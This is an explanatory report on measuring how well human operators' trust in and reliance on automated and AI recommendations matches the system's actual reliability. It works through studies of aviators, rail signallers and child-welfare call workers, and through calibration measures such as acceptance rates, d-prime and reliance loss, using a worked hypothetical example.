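Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with 70% reliable automation and two with 90% reliable automation, and filled in the Jian checklist after each trial. Neither the trust scores nor the automation's reliability significantly predicted how much the aviators used it. They delegated some tasks more often than others: resource management in 59 of 68 cases, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

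The aviators who had expressed more trust in automated systems before the experiment also reported more trust in this one. A questionnaire score can therefore reflect the operator's general attitude to automation as much as the system being rated.

The study is too small to show that trust and use are unrelated. With 17 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and Patton and Wickens had found that the usual correlation between trust and dependence is quite low. Five minutes is also a short time to notice that automation is right 70% of the time rather than 90%, especially while doing four tasks at once. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have found both levels good enough.

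In other experiments, people did respond to reliability. In *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use* (Short, 2026), 371 people in two experiments decided whether a school should close because of expected snow, with the help of forecasts that were also 70% or 90% reliable. Trust, dependence and accuracy all increased with reliability, although people still tended to depend too little on the better forecasts. In a driving simulator, 16 people used cruise control 77% of the time when it worked well and 43% when it worked badly, but the difference emerged only after about 50 seconds. The aviators' behaviour may therefore be typical of people under heavy workload and not of operators in general.

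### What decision logs show

In many workplaces, the system already logs what it recommended and whether the operator accepted it. This log covers every case, costs little and doesn't interrupt anyone. Once the evaluator has ground truth for a sample of cases, the evaluator can also use it to count how often operators follow wrong recommendations and override right ones. The next section turns these counts into measures of calibration.

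Operators accept AI recommendations for many reasons besides trust. They may have reached the same conclusion independently, had no time to check, or wanted to avoid writing the explanation required for an override. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a form and a supervisor's signature, the log partly measures how much extra work an override takes. Evaluators should therefore record every change to the screen or the approval rules, as they would for changes to the AI system itself.

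Some trust scores mainly measure whether people accept a system's output. The testbed in *CRiDiT* combines people's ratings with whether they accepted or rejected the output. After its adjustments, acceptance counts for 84.5% of the score and the ratings for 15.5%. Such a score can't show that people are using a system they don't trust, because it counts use as trust.

Totals can also hide differences between operators. Half of a team might accept everything while the other half checks carefully. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) study how much the agreement between decisions and risk scores at a child abuse hotline varies with workers' experience. An evaluator can do the same only if the log identifies each operator, at least by a code.

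Recorded conversations can supply some of the reasons that logs leave out. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. In a log, a decision that agrees with a middling score looks the same whether or not the score influenced it. But transcripts take a long time to analyse, and people don't say everything they think, particularly when being recorded.

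### Recording a first judgement

To tell whether the system influenced operators or they already agreed with it, an evaluator can have them record their own answer before they see the system's recommendation and a final answer afterwards. If an operator's first answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the system's, the final answer shows whether the operator switched. The colour experiment by Holland and colleagues and the ship experiments both measured reliance this way.

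In month 6 of the hypothetical example, operators accepted 80 wrong recommendations. Suppose their first judgements were available, and in 50 of these cases the operator was right at first but switched to the system's wrong answer. In the other 30, the operator had made the same mistake as the system. An acceptance log records all 80 in the same way, but the two groups need different remedies. In the 50 cases, operators relied too much on the system. In the other 30, they needed to be better at the task, and trusting the system less might not have helped.

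The design adds work to every case, and it removes one of the main benefits of automation if the operator would otherwise have left routine cases to the system. It also doesn't suit every kind of work. A doctor can decide whether a scan looks suspicious before seeing what the software marked, but it is rarely practical for a programmer to write a whole program before seeing the AI's version.

Giving a first judgement before seeing the AI's advice may also change what operators do next. Some designers require this step to make people think before they see the advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) reports mixed results from studies of such measures against over-reliance and under-reliance. An evaluator still can't assume that operators who give a first judgement behave like those who don't. The evaluator could ask for one in a random one case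 in 20 and compare how often operators accept wrong recommendations with and without it. The difference gives a rough estimate of how much the measurement changes their behaviour.

### Time, evidence, gaze and interruptions

Checking usually takes time, so the time between a recommendation and the operator's decision gives some idea of how carefully the operator checked. Very short times are the most informative. Someone who approves a ten-page document four seconds after opening it has not read it. Long times are ambiguous, because the operator may have been studying the case or answering the phone. Operators also decide faster when they are experienced or the case is easy, so the evaluator should compare each operator's times with their own earlier times on similar cases.

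A log of which files, images or sources the operator opened comes closer to measuring whether the operator checked the AI's recommendation. If a recommendation depends on a patient's earlier scan and the operator never opened that scan, the operator can't have checked the recommendation against it. But operators can open a file without reading it, and they also use information that the software doesn't record, such as a conversation with the patient.

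Eye tracking can show whether the operator looked at the relevant part of the screen but not whether they understood it, and many workplaces would find the equipment intrusive. Other bodily measures are harder to interpret, because a fast heartbeat, for example, may only mean that the work is hard. Ranes and colleagues recorded heart activity and eye movements but left both out of their analysis, and they argue that measures of arousal reflect stress more directly than trust.

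For systems that act continuously, such as an autopilot or an AI agent carrying out a long task, the evaluator can record when operators interrupt. An interruption can mean that the operator has caught an error, distrusts the system in general, or has information the system lacks. The evaluator needs to know what the system would have done next, but often nobody can find out because the interruption prevented it.

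Operators may work differently if they know someone is recording these details. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to follow automation uncritically when they are accountable to others. If managers use the times to judge performance, operators may also leave documents open without reading them, to make it look as if they had. Passive logs disturb the work less than questionnaires do, but only if operators don't expect to be rewarded or punished for what the logs contain.

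### Rail signallers in four centres

Few studies have compared stated trust with behaviour in a real workplace. In one exception, researchers observed signallers in four British signalling centres who supervised Automated Route Setting. The system sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which goes first when trains run late. It does not announce which route it will set next. Signallers who expect a bad decision often set the route themselves before the system does. An acceptance log would be of little use here because the system makes no recommendations to accept or reject.

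An observer watched 24 sessions of 90 minutes, three at each of eight workstations, all at the same time of day. Every five seconds, the observer noted whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated, which counted as quiet time. In a test, a second observer's notes agreed with the first's 80% of the time. The 21 signallers, three of whom took part twice, had all used the system for at least five years. They also rated 19 statements about the system on a five-point scale.

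In similar conditions, individual signallers spent from 1% to 19% of their time intervening, 16% to 73% monitoring, and 4% to 66% in quiet time. To allow for differences between workstations, the researchers compared signallers who had worked at the same one. Those who intervened the least agreed more strongly with "I trust ARS" and said they understood the system better. Those with the most quiet time also found the system easier to understand. Monitoring time was not related to any of the signallers' answers, perhaps because they regarded monitoring as part of the job whether or not they trusted the system.

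The comparisons covered only 19 signallers. With 19 statements and three activities, there were 57 possible differences, of which about three would look significant by chance. The researchers found nine, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single difference. The signallers answered the questions after the session, so it is unclear whether low trust led them to intervene or intervening often lowered their trust. A single session also may not show how an operator usually works, since one signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, at the same workstation and with no reported problems on either day.

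The study did not establish how often the system chose the right route, so the signallers who intervened most may have been overriding good decisions or catching bad ones. The signallers' answers did show specificity, because they all agreed that the system performs well in normal conditions but strongly disagreed that it does during disruption. The average rating of overall trust was neutral, so it does not show this difference.

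Even a careful observer affects the work. The observer told the signallers to carry on as if nobody were there, but the definition of quiet time included conversations with the researcher.

### When a fault showed call workers the wrong scores

It would be unethical to show child-welfare workers false risk scores to find out whether they notice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault showed workers false scores, and the county was open about it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which predates the paper of the same title by Fogliato and colleagues, used the county's records to find out what the workers had done.

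When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to *screen in* the case, which means a social worker will investigate it. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records to estimate each child's risk of having to leave home and risk of another call, and it shows the call worker the highest score in the case. If any child's score for leaving home is 18 or more, the tool flags the case, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

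The fault wrongly set some of the scores' inputs to zero. The researchers later recalculated each score from corrected data. Most of the scores workers saw had been right or nearly right, but some had been too high or too low. If workers had followed the tool blindly, they would have treated cases with the same displayed score alike, regardless of the recalculated score.

The researchers left out cases without a score. They also left out cases that were already under investigation or that the law required the county to investigate, since the call worker had no decision to make in these. That left 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017. The workers clearly paid attention to the tool, though they did not follow it blindly. They screened in about 45% of all cases both before and after its introduction, but among cases whose recalculated score called for a flag, the share they screened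 in rose from 58% to 71%.

| Cases after the tool's introduction | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All cases that the tool flagged | 66% |
| Flagged cases whose recalculated score did not call for a flag | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | around 30% |

When the tool underestimated the risk, workers screened in about twice as many cases as when it displayed a similar score that was correct or too high. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. Among the screened-in cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers later provided services in more than half of those the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the rest.

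The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers corrected for these only at the top of the range, and they still screened in 57% of the cases that should not have had a flag. In their later regression analysis, Fogliato and colleagues confirmed that workers overrode the tool appropriately in most cases, but found a slight tendency to follow it too readily when screening out required a supervisor's approval. The records can't show whether the workers believed the flag or wanted to avoid asking the supervisor.

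The results also do not show that workers noticed any errors. If workers always gave some weight to the score and some to what they had heard on the call, they would screen in more of the underestimated cases because those cases sounded worse, even without suspecting that the score was wrong. The researchers could have measured how much the score changed workers' judgements if the workers had recorded a first judgement before seeing it.

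The recalculated score is what the tool should have displayed, but even a correctly calculated score can be a poor prediction. Some of the information behind it also changed as cases developed, for example when the county identified a different person as the suspected abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this had little effect on the scores. But if investigations added information that raised the recalculated scores, the tool would appear to have underestimated the screened-in cases more than it did. The outcome data are also incomplete, because nobody knows which screened-out families would have received services if they had been screened in.

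The workers heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions without a score. Other operators may lack these advantages, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started the job after the tool arrived would do as well. An evaluator at another organisation can't assume that its operators would, but can repeat the method. When a fault is found, the organisation can check its old logs to see what operators did with the wrong output, provided that it stored what the system displayed and not only the corrected value.

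### Why trust and behaviour disagree

The call workers could reasonably trust the score and still override it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool predicts only some of what matters to the decision. A worker may accept that a family is at high long-term risk but know that someone investigated the family last week. In such work, trusting the tool is different from following it, so an override is not a sign of distrust.

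Operators may also follow a system they don't trust, either because they are busy or because overriding it takes effort. A questionnaire asks about the system in general, while each decision concerns one case. The signallers' neutral rating of overall trust would have been a poor guide to how they would act on a quiet afternoon or during a major disruption. If a questionnaire can't distinguish a fairly good system from a very good one, its scores may stay the same while behaviour changes.

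To find out whether operators are missing errors, an evaluator should compare their behaviour with ground truth. An operator who says the system is often wrong but approves its output unread will miss as many errors as one who believes it is perfect. Asking operators to estimate how many of the next 100 outputs will be correct is a better way to find out whether they know how reliable the system is, for instance after training or an update, when there are few decisions to analyse. Questionnaires are useful for comparing an organisation's results with published ones, and for asking about things the estimates don't cover, such as whether operators understand how the system works.

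Records of what operators believe and what they do are most useful when they come from the same operators in the same week. Suppose operators approve nearly everything within seconds, and the system is right 80% of the time. If they expect 98 of the next 100 outputs to be right, they need to learn how often the system fails. If they expect 80, they already know how often it fails, and the evaluator should look at their workload and at how hard the software makes it to reject an output.

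## Calculating how well trust matches reliability

An evaluator who has ground truth and a log of operators' decisions can calculate how well the two match in many ways, some of which lead to opposite conclusions about the same month. In the hypothetical example from the first section, a system makes 2,000 recommendations a month, and 95% of them are right. Operators accept 40 of its 100 errors in month 1 and 80 in month 6, yet by some measures they improved.

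### Acceptance compared with accuracy

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

gap = share of recommendations accepted − share of recommendations that were right

Operators accepted 1,845 recommendations in month 1 (92.25%) and 1,961 in month 6 (98.05%). The gap was −2.75 percentage points in month 1 and +3.05 in month 6, so calibration looks about equally good in both months, even though operators accepted twice as many errors in month 6. The gap depends only on how many recommendations operators accept, not on which ones. An operator who accepted 95% of them at random would have a gap of zero but let through about 95 of the 100 errors.

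Agreement has the same weakness in real data. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely. Clinicians who read MRI scans tended to stick to their own first answers, which limited how much the AI could help.

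Calculating the gap separately for each kind of case makes it more informative. Suppose the system in the example reads scans, and 1,600 of the 2,000 cases come from an old scanner and 400 from a new one. The new scanner's images are sharper, so people find them easier to read, but the software was not trained on images like them.

| | System right | Accepted in month 1 | Accepted in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
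| Old scanner | 98.75% | 94.7% | 98.8% |
| New scanner | 80% | 82.5% | 95% |
| All cases | 95% | 92.25% | 98.05% |

In month 6, acceptance matches accuracy almost exactly on the old scanner but is 15 points too high on the new one. The overall gap is only three points because just a fifth of the cases come from the new scanner. However, the evaluator has to choose how to group the cases in advance, and each further division leaves fewer errors to count in each group.

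### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

A better basic measure uses two rates:

acceptance of right advice = right recommendations accepted ÷ all right recommendations

acceptance of wrong advice = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

The share of correct recommendations that operators accept rises from 95% (1,805 of 1,900) to 99% (1,881 of 1,900), and the share of incorrect ones they accept rises from 40% to 80%. Operators therefore override fewer good recommendations, but they also catch far fewer errors. The second rate is usually less certain because errors are scarce. The sample of 200 accepted cases in the second section still gives an estimate of about 80% for month 6, but with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 88%.

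In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) defines the *reliance slope* as the rate at which someone accepts right recommendations minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. The slope is 100 points for someone who accepts every right recommendation and no wrong one, and zero for someone who accepts both equally often. In the example, the slope falls from 55 points to 19.

The slope can't replace the two rates. An operator who accepts 60% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice also has a slope of 55, but would needlessly override 760 recommendations a month instead of 95. The slope also falls when operators become more willing to accept all advice, even if they can still tell right from wrong advice as well as before.

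### Signal detection

Signal detection theory measures a person's ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their general readiness to accept advice. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use it in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* to score people who check an AI's work.

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations usually look sounder than wrong ones, but the impressions overlap. In the standard version, they form two bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong. The operator accepts any recommendation that looks sounder than a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). The position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves is the *criterion*, *c*. A negative *c* means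 that the operator leans towards accepting.

The two acceptance rates are enough to calculate both numbers, even though nobody can observe the impressions. Let *H* be the acceptance rate for right advice and *F* the rate for wrong advice. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.95) is about 1.64.

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

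| | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1.64 | −0.25 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Month 6 | 2.33 | 0.84 | 1.49 | −1.58 |

Operators became much more willing to accept advice, and this change is far too large to be chance. They apparently also became worse at telling right advice from wrong, but the evidence for this is borderline because the estimate of *F* rests on only 100 errors a month. Most of the fall in the reliance slope reflects the greater willingness to accept advice, since the slope would still have fallen from 55 points to about 26 if *d′* had stayed at 1.90 and only the criterion had moved.

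The calculation fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite, so Peh and colleagues apply a correction. A common correction adds half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total. An operator who accepted 10 errors out of 10 then scores 95%, and one who accepted 100 out of 100 scores 99.5%, so when there are few errors, the result depends heavily on their number. The definition of a "hit" also matters when comparing studies. Peh and colleagues count correcting an error as a hit, which leaves *d′* unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*.

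### Mistakes and their cost

Counting wrong final decisions shows whether decisions got better, which none of these measures does. Because the recommendations are yes-or-no, a final decision is wrong whenever an operator overrides a right recommendation or accepts a wrong one. Operators made 95 + 40 = 135 mistakes in month 1 and 19 + 80 = 99 in month 6. The system alone would have made 100. By this count, month 6 was clearly better, although the operators' checking reduced mistakes by a net one.

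The count weights both kinds of mistake equally. But an accepted error could be five times as bad as a needless override, for example if a colleague later rechecks every override.

cost = needless overrides + 5 × accepted errors

The cost is 95 + 200 = 295 in month 1 and 19 + 400 = 419 in month 6, compared with 500 if operators had accepted everything. Month 1 has the lower cost only if an accepted error costs more than 1.9 times as much as a needless override. An evaluator may be confident that the ratio is above 1.9 without knowing its exact value.

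The costs also determine how ready operators should be to accept. An operator should accept when the expected cost of accepting is lower than that of overriding. With two bell curves of equal width, that puts the best criterion at

*c** = ln(cost ratio × number of wrong recommendations ÷ number of right ones) ÷ *d′*

With a cost ratio of 5, the best criterion in month 1 is ln(5 × 100 ÷ 1,900) ÷ 1.90, or −0.70, almost the same as the operators' criterion. In month 6, the best criterion is −0.90, but the operators' was −1.58, which fits Peh and colleagues' definition of over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. Moving to the best criterion would have reduced the month 6 cost from 419 to about 377. To get back to 295, operators would also have had to become better at recognising errors. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the best criterion in month 6 would be −1.98, and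 the operators would have been slightly too strict.

### How the advice changed first judgements

Other measures require operators to record a first judgement before they see the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use only the cases in which that judgement differs from the advice, and calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

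relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

They call the pair the *appropriateness of reliance*. Both ratios would be 100% for someone who always knew whom to believe.

Suppose that, in both months, operators' first judgements were wrong on 190 of the 1,900 cases the system got right, and right on 70 of the 100 it got wrong. The operators alone would have been right 89% of the time.

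| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 95 of 190 (50%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Month 6 | 171 of 190 (90%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

The operators' own skill did not change. In month 1, they kept half of their own mistakes when the system could have corrected them, and in month 6 they gave up most of their correct answers when the system was wrong. The ratios leave out the 30 cases in which the operator and the system made the same mistake, although those errors still reach patients or customers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which studies how reliance changes when one answer is much rarer than the other, notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start.

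In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. When the software highlighted the words behind its answer, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, a borderline significant change, and relative self-reliance stayed about the same. The researchers interpreted the low relative AI reliance as severe under-reliance. But participants got no feedback during the main task, and the reviews had been selected so that the advice was right exactly half the time, so ignoring it would lower accuracy little on average.

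Taking first judgements into account also changes the signal detection results. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's right answers 34% of the time and rejected its wrong ones 80% of the time. Those rates give a *d′* of only about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, which indicates a clear reluctance to switch. In the hypothetical example, the month 1 criterion is −0.70 across all cases but +0.53 among disagreements, so operators who accept 92% of recommendations can still be reluctant to switch when they disagree.

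Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right but rejected only 47% of its wrong answers. Accuracy was still about 4.5 points higher than with AI advice, because the AI was right much more often than wrong. If its errors had been far more harmful than people's, AI advice might have been the better option.

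Lee proposes a set of measures of whether people and an AI are ready to work together, several of which also need first judgements.

| Measure | Calculation | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-help | wrong at first, right at the end ÷ all cases | 4.75% | 8.55% |
| AI-harm | right at first, wrong at the end ÷ all cases | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Missed help | wrong at first, rejected right advice ÷ all cases | 4.75% | 0.95% |
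| Regret | wrong at the end although the operator or system had been right ÷ all cases | 5.25% | 3.45% |
| Team gain over AI | accuracy of final decisions − accuracy of system | −1.75 points | +0.05 points |

Only AI-harm got worse. The other measures improved because they count every mistake equally and good advice is much more common than bad. An organisation that reported only regret and team gain would conclude that its operators were using the system better.

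Lee also measures *retention*, the absolute change in a calibration measure between sessions, and *transfer*, the absolute difference between tasks or versions. A drop in the reliance slope from 55 to 19 gives the same retention score as a rise from 19 to 55. An operator who is equally careless in every session also appears to have perfect retention. The evaluator therefore has to report the calibration values too.

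### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

Operators can follow a system too often, or follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these two errors by comparing real decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

Their *reliance level* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The example has 260 disagreements a month (190 + 70). Operators followed the AI in 105 of them in month 1 (40%) and 221 in month 6 (85%).

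Suppose the only useful clue is which scanner took the image. The old scanner accounts for 176 of the disagreements, and the system is right in all of them. The new one accounts for the other 84, of which the system is right in 14 and the operator in 70. An ideal decision-maker would follow the system on the old scanner and the operator on the new one, so the appropriate reliance level is 176 of 260, or 68%. This would resolve 246 disagreements correctly. Adding the 1,710 cases in which both were right from the start gives 1,956 correct decisions, which Guo and colleagues call the rational benchmark, *R*. Their baseline is the better of always following the system (1,900 correct) and always following the operator (1,780). The difference between benchmark and baseline, Δ, is 56 decisions, the most that combining system and operator could add.

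They then ask how well an ideal decision-maker could do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real operators did. In month 6, the operators followed the AI 221 times. To match that, the ideal decision-maker would have to accept the AI's answer in all 176 old-scanner disagreements and in 45 of the new-scanner ones, and would expect to make 1,926 correct decisions (*R*ₘ). The real operators made 1,901 (*B*).

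reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ Δ = (1,956 − 1,926) ÷ 56 = 0.54

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ Δ = (1,926 − 1,901) ÷ 56 = 0.45

Of the 55 correct decisions lost in month 6, operators lost 30 by following the system too often and 25 by following it in the wrong cases. The same method works with costs instead of correct decisions.

| | Month 1 (too little reliance) | Month 6 (too much reliance) |
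|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions lost through the reliance level | 71 | 30 |
| Correct decisions lost through poor discrimination | 20 | 25 |
| Cost of the reliance level, if accepted errors cost five times as much | 71 | 180 |
| Cost of poor discrimination, on the same assumption | 60 | 75 |

If all errors are weighted equally, the wrong reliance level did more harm in month 1 than in month 6. If accepted errors are weighted five times as heavily, it did far more harm in month 6.

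The distinction affects what an organisation should do. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. A general warning to trust the AI less would have helped them little, but a way to recognise its likely mistakes could have helped a lot.

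The results depend on what information the ideal decision-maker is assumed to have. If every case is unique, as with written documents, a calculation from past data can produce an ideal decision-maker who knows each answer in advance. Real people then appear to have missed clues that nobody could have used. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases. An evaluator with only a few hundred disagreements would have to use broad groups.

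### Stated trust

When operators estimate how many of the next 100 outputs will be right, the basic measure is again a gap, the estimate minus the system's reliability. Averaging these gaps can cancel out opposite errors. If the system is right 95% of the time, and one operator expects 90 right outputs while another expects 100, their average gap is zero. The evaluator should therefore also average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs, which here gives five points.

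To find out whether trust follows reliability over several periods or versions, researchers often calculate a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It can be seriously misleading. The operator in the first section who expected 78%, 80% and 82% from versions that were right 60%, 80% and 100% of the time has a perfect correlation of 1, because the estimates rise in step with reliability. Resolution is better measured by the slope of trust against reliability:

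slope = Σ(*R* − mean *R*)(*T* − mean *T*) ÷ Σ(*R* − mean *R*)²

Here *R* is the reliability in each period and *T* is the operator's estimate of it. The slope is 80 ÷ 800 = 0.1, so trust changed by one point for every ten points of reliability. The ideal slope is 1, but an operator whose estimates are always 20 points too high also has a slope of 1, so the evaluator needs the gap as well. Neither the slope nor the correlation can be calculated if reliability stays the same, as it does in months 1 and 6. With only six monthly measurements, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

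Lee uses the term *calibration gap* differently, to mean the average absolute difference between people's confidence in their final decision and whether it was correct (1 or 0). This measure rewards overconfidence. Someone who is right 80% of the time and always says "80%" is perfectly calibrated but has a gap of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Always saying "100%" would reduce the gap to 0.20. Squaring each difference before averaging corrects this and gives the *Brier score*, where lower is better. Always saying "80%" then scores 0.16, and always saying "100%" scores 0.20. The same correction works when operators estimate the chance that a particular recommendation is right.

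### Disagreements over appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of appropriate reliance in their April 2026 review of 22 experiments. Ten studies took the *traditional* view, in which every accepted error is over-reliance. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' definition, and two used a *dominance* view, based on whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful. A person who starts out wrong and switches to the AI's right answer shows appropriate reliance under the first definition, correct AI reliance under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third.

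The formulas also give very different percentages for the same team. In month 6, operators accepted 80 of the AI's 100 errors, so traditional over-reliance was 80%. They had started with the right answer in 70 of those 100 cases and abandoned it in 50, which is 71%. The review's own formula divides the same 50 by all 260 disagreements, giving 19%, and Lee's AI-harm divides them by all 2,000 cases, giving 2.5%.

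Raees and Papangelis want researchers to agree on standard measures, though different measures arguably serve different purposes. Someone responsible for patients' safety needs to know about all 80 accepted errors, while someone training the operators needs to know that the operator's first judgement was right in 50 of them. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that the right levels of their two ratios depend on the task. Researchers could agree on standard measures and still serve these different purposes if they published the underlying counts. For yes-or-no decisions, the first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Anyone who has all eight counts can calculate any of the four percentages.

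It is harder to decide what counts as appropriate reliance. In their experiment, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and AI together outperform either one alone. Month 1 fails that test because 93.25% of final decisions were correct, compared with 95% for the system alone. Month 6 passes with 95.05%, a margin of one decision. If accepted errors are the more serious mistake, the wrong month passes. Campagner and colleagues' catalogue of measures includes a stricter definition, which requires both of Schemmer's ratios to be 100%, but hardly any team could achieve that.

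Benk and Sokol, whose October 2026 criticism the first section described, question whether trust calibration is the right goal. They argue that better mathematics, such as the framework of Guo and colleagues, is not enough, because the framework works only once someone has settled the options, the possible outcomes and their value. In many real decisions, they say, this is the difficult part. In the scanner example, an operator might do best to order another scan, but a log that has only "accept" and "override" can't record that choice.

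The best reply is that an organisation still has to know how often its operators miss errors on well-defined questions, and Benk and Sokol accept calibration for those. Having to state the options and their downsides is also useful. If an organisation can't say what a mistake would be, it should not report a calibration score. Benk and Sokol would prefer to judge how people reach a decision, but they concede that this is difficult too, since most people would find it absurd to say that the injured hiker in their example chose successfully.

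### Which measure to use

If an organisation has only an acceptance log and ground truth, the most useful figures are the rates at which operators accept right and wrong advice, along with the counts used to calculate them. The other measures need more data, which is worth collecting when the organisation has to decide what to change.

| Question | Measure | What it needs besides the log and ground truth |
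|---|---|---|
| Do operators accept about as often as the system is right? | Acceptance minus accuracy, for each kind of case | The kind of each case |
| How many of the system's errors get past them? | Acceptance of wrong advice | Nothing more |
| Have they become more lenient, or worse at spotting errors? | Criterion and *d′* | Enough errors to estimate both rates |
| Did their decisions become less harmful? | Weighted cost | The relative cost of each mistake |
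| Did the system change their minds for better or worse? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | First judgements |
| Should they follow it less, or in different cases? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | First judgements, costs and the information available in each case |
| Do they know how reliable it is? | Estimate minus reliability | Operators' estimates |
| Does their trust change when its reliability does? | Slope of trust against reliability | Estimates from several periods with different reliability |

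## Following the same operators for weeks and months

In the hypothetical example, operators accepted 40% of the system's errors in month 1 and 80% in month 6, although the system was wrong equally often in both months. The same operators may have become less careful, or less careful operators may have replaced careful ones who left, without any individual changing. The two monthly figures would look the same in either case, so an evaluator has to follow the same operators over time and keep measuring the system's error rate.

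### What to record

The evaluator uses the operator codes in the log to link each person's decisions with their repeated answers to the same short question. The first measurement should come before the operator starts using the system, or soon after. People often change most in the first days, so weekly measurements for a month and monthly ones after that are better than evenly spaced ones. The evaluator should also count how many cases each operator has handled, because two people who started on the same day can have very different amounts of experience.

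When a repeated survey doesn't keep the same participants, its results can change a lot even if no one's behavior does. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times in six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 52.4% (11 of 21 people) in the first survey to 95.7% (22 of 23) in the third. But participation was voluntary, and some people left while others joined. The 22 daily users in the third survey could be the original 11 plus 11 newcomers who already used AI every day.

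Evaluators need to measure reliability in every period by checking a fresh random sample of cases against ground truth. Suppose the system in the example had improved from 95% to 98% accuracy by month 6. It would then have made 40 errors that month instead of 100, and operators who accepted 80% of those errors would have let 32 through, fewer than the 40 they let through in month 1. An evaluator who had measured reliability only at the start would not know that fewer errors were getting through.

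The evaluator should also keep a dated record of changes to the system, the screen, the approval rules, training and staffing. If reliance jumps in the week of an update, the update is a likely cause, whereas a slow rise between updates looks more like drift.

Individual trends are hard to see in real errors alone. If 20 operators share 100 errors a month, each sees about five. An operator who accepts 40% of errors in the long run will, by chance, accept at least four of the five in about one month out of 11. So in a team of 20, one or two people would seem to have become careless each month. The evaluator can plant extra errors, or combine the data from all the operators in a statistical model.

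### Experience, updates and dropout

A suitable model for operators' estimates of reliability describes each operator's gap, meaning the estimate minus the system's actual reliability in the same month:

gap = *a* + *aᵢ* + (*b* + *bᵢ*) × months of experience + effect of the current version + chance

Here *a* is the typical starting gap and *b* is the typical change per month, or drift. The terms *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* describe how operator *i* differs from the others in starting gap and monthly change. This is called a *mixed-effects model*. Some studies leave out *bᵢ*, which assumes that everyone changes at the same rate. A few people who change quickly and supply much of the data can then make the average trend look more certain than it is.

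If all operators start on the same day, their experience increases in step with calendar time, so the model can't separate the effect of experience from that of anything else that changed at work. Staggering the start dates helps separate these effects. The table shows the share of the system's errors that two groups accept under each of two explanations.

| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
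| Started in January | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Started in April, if experience causes the rise | – | 40% | 60% |
| Started in April, if a growing workload affects everyone | – | 60% | 80% |

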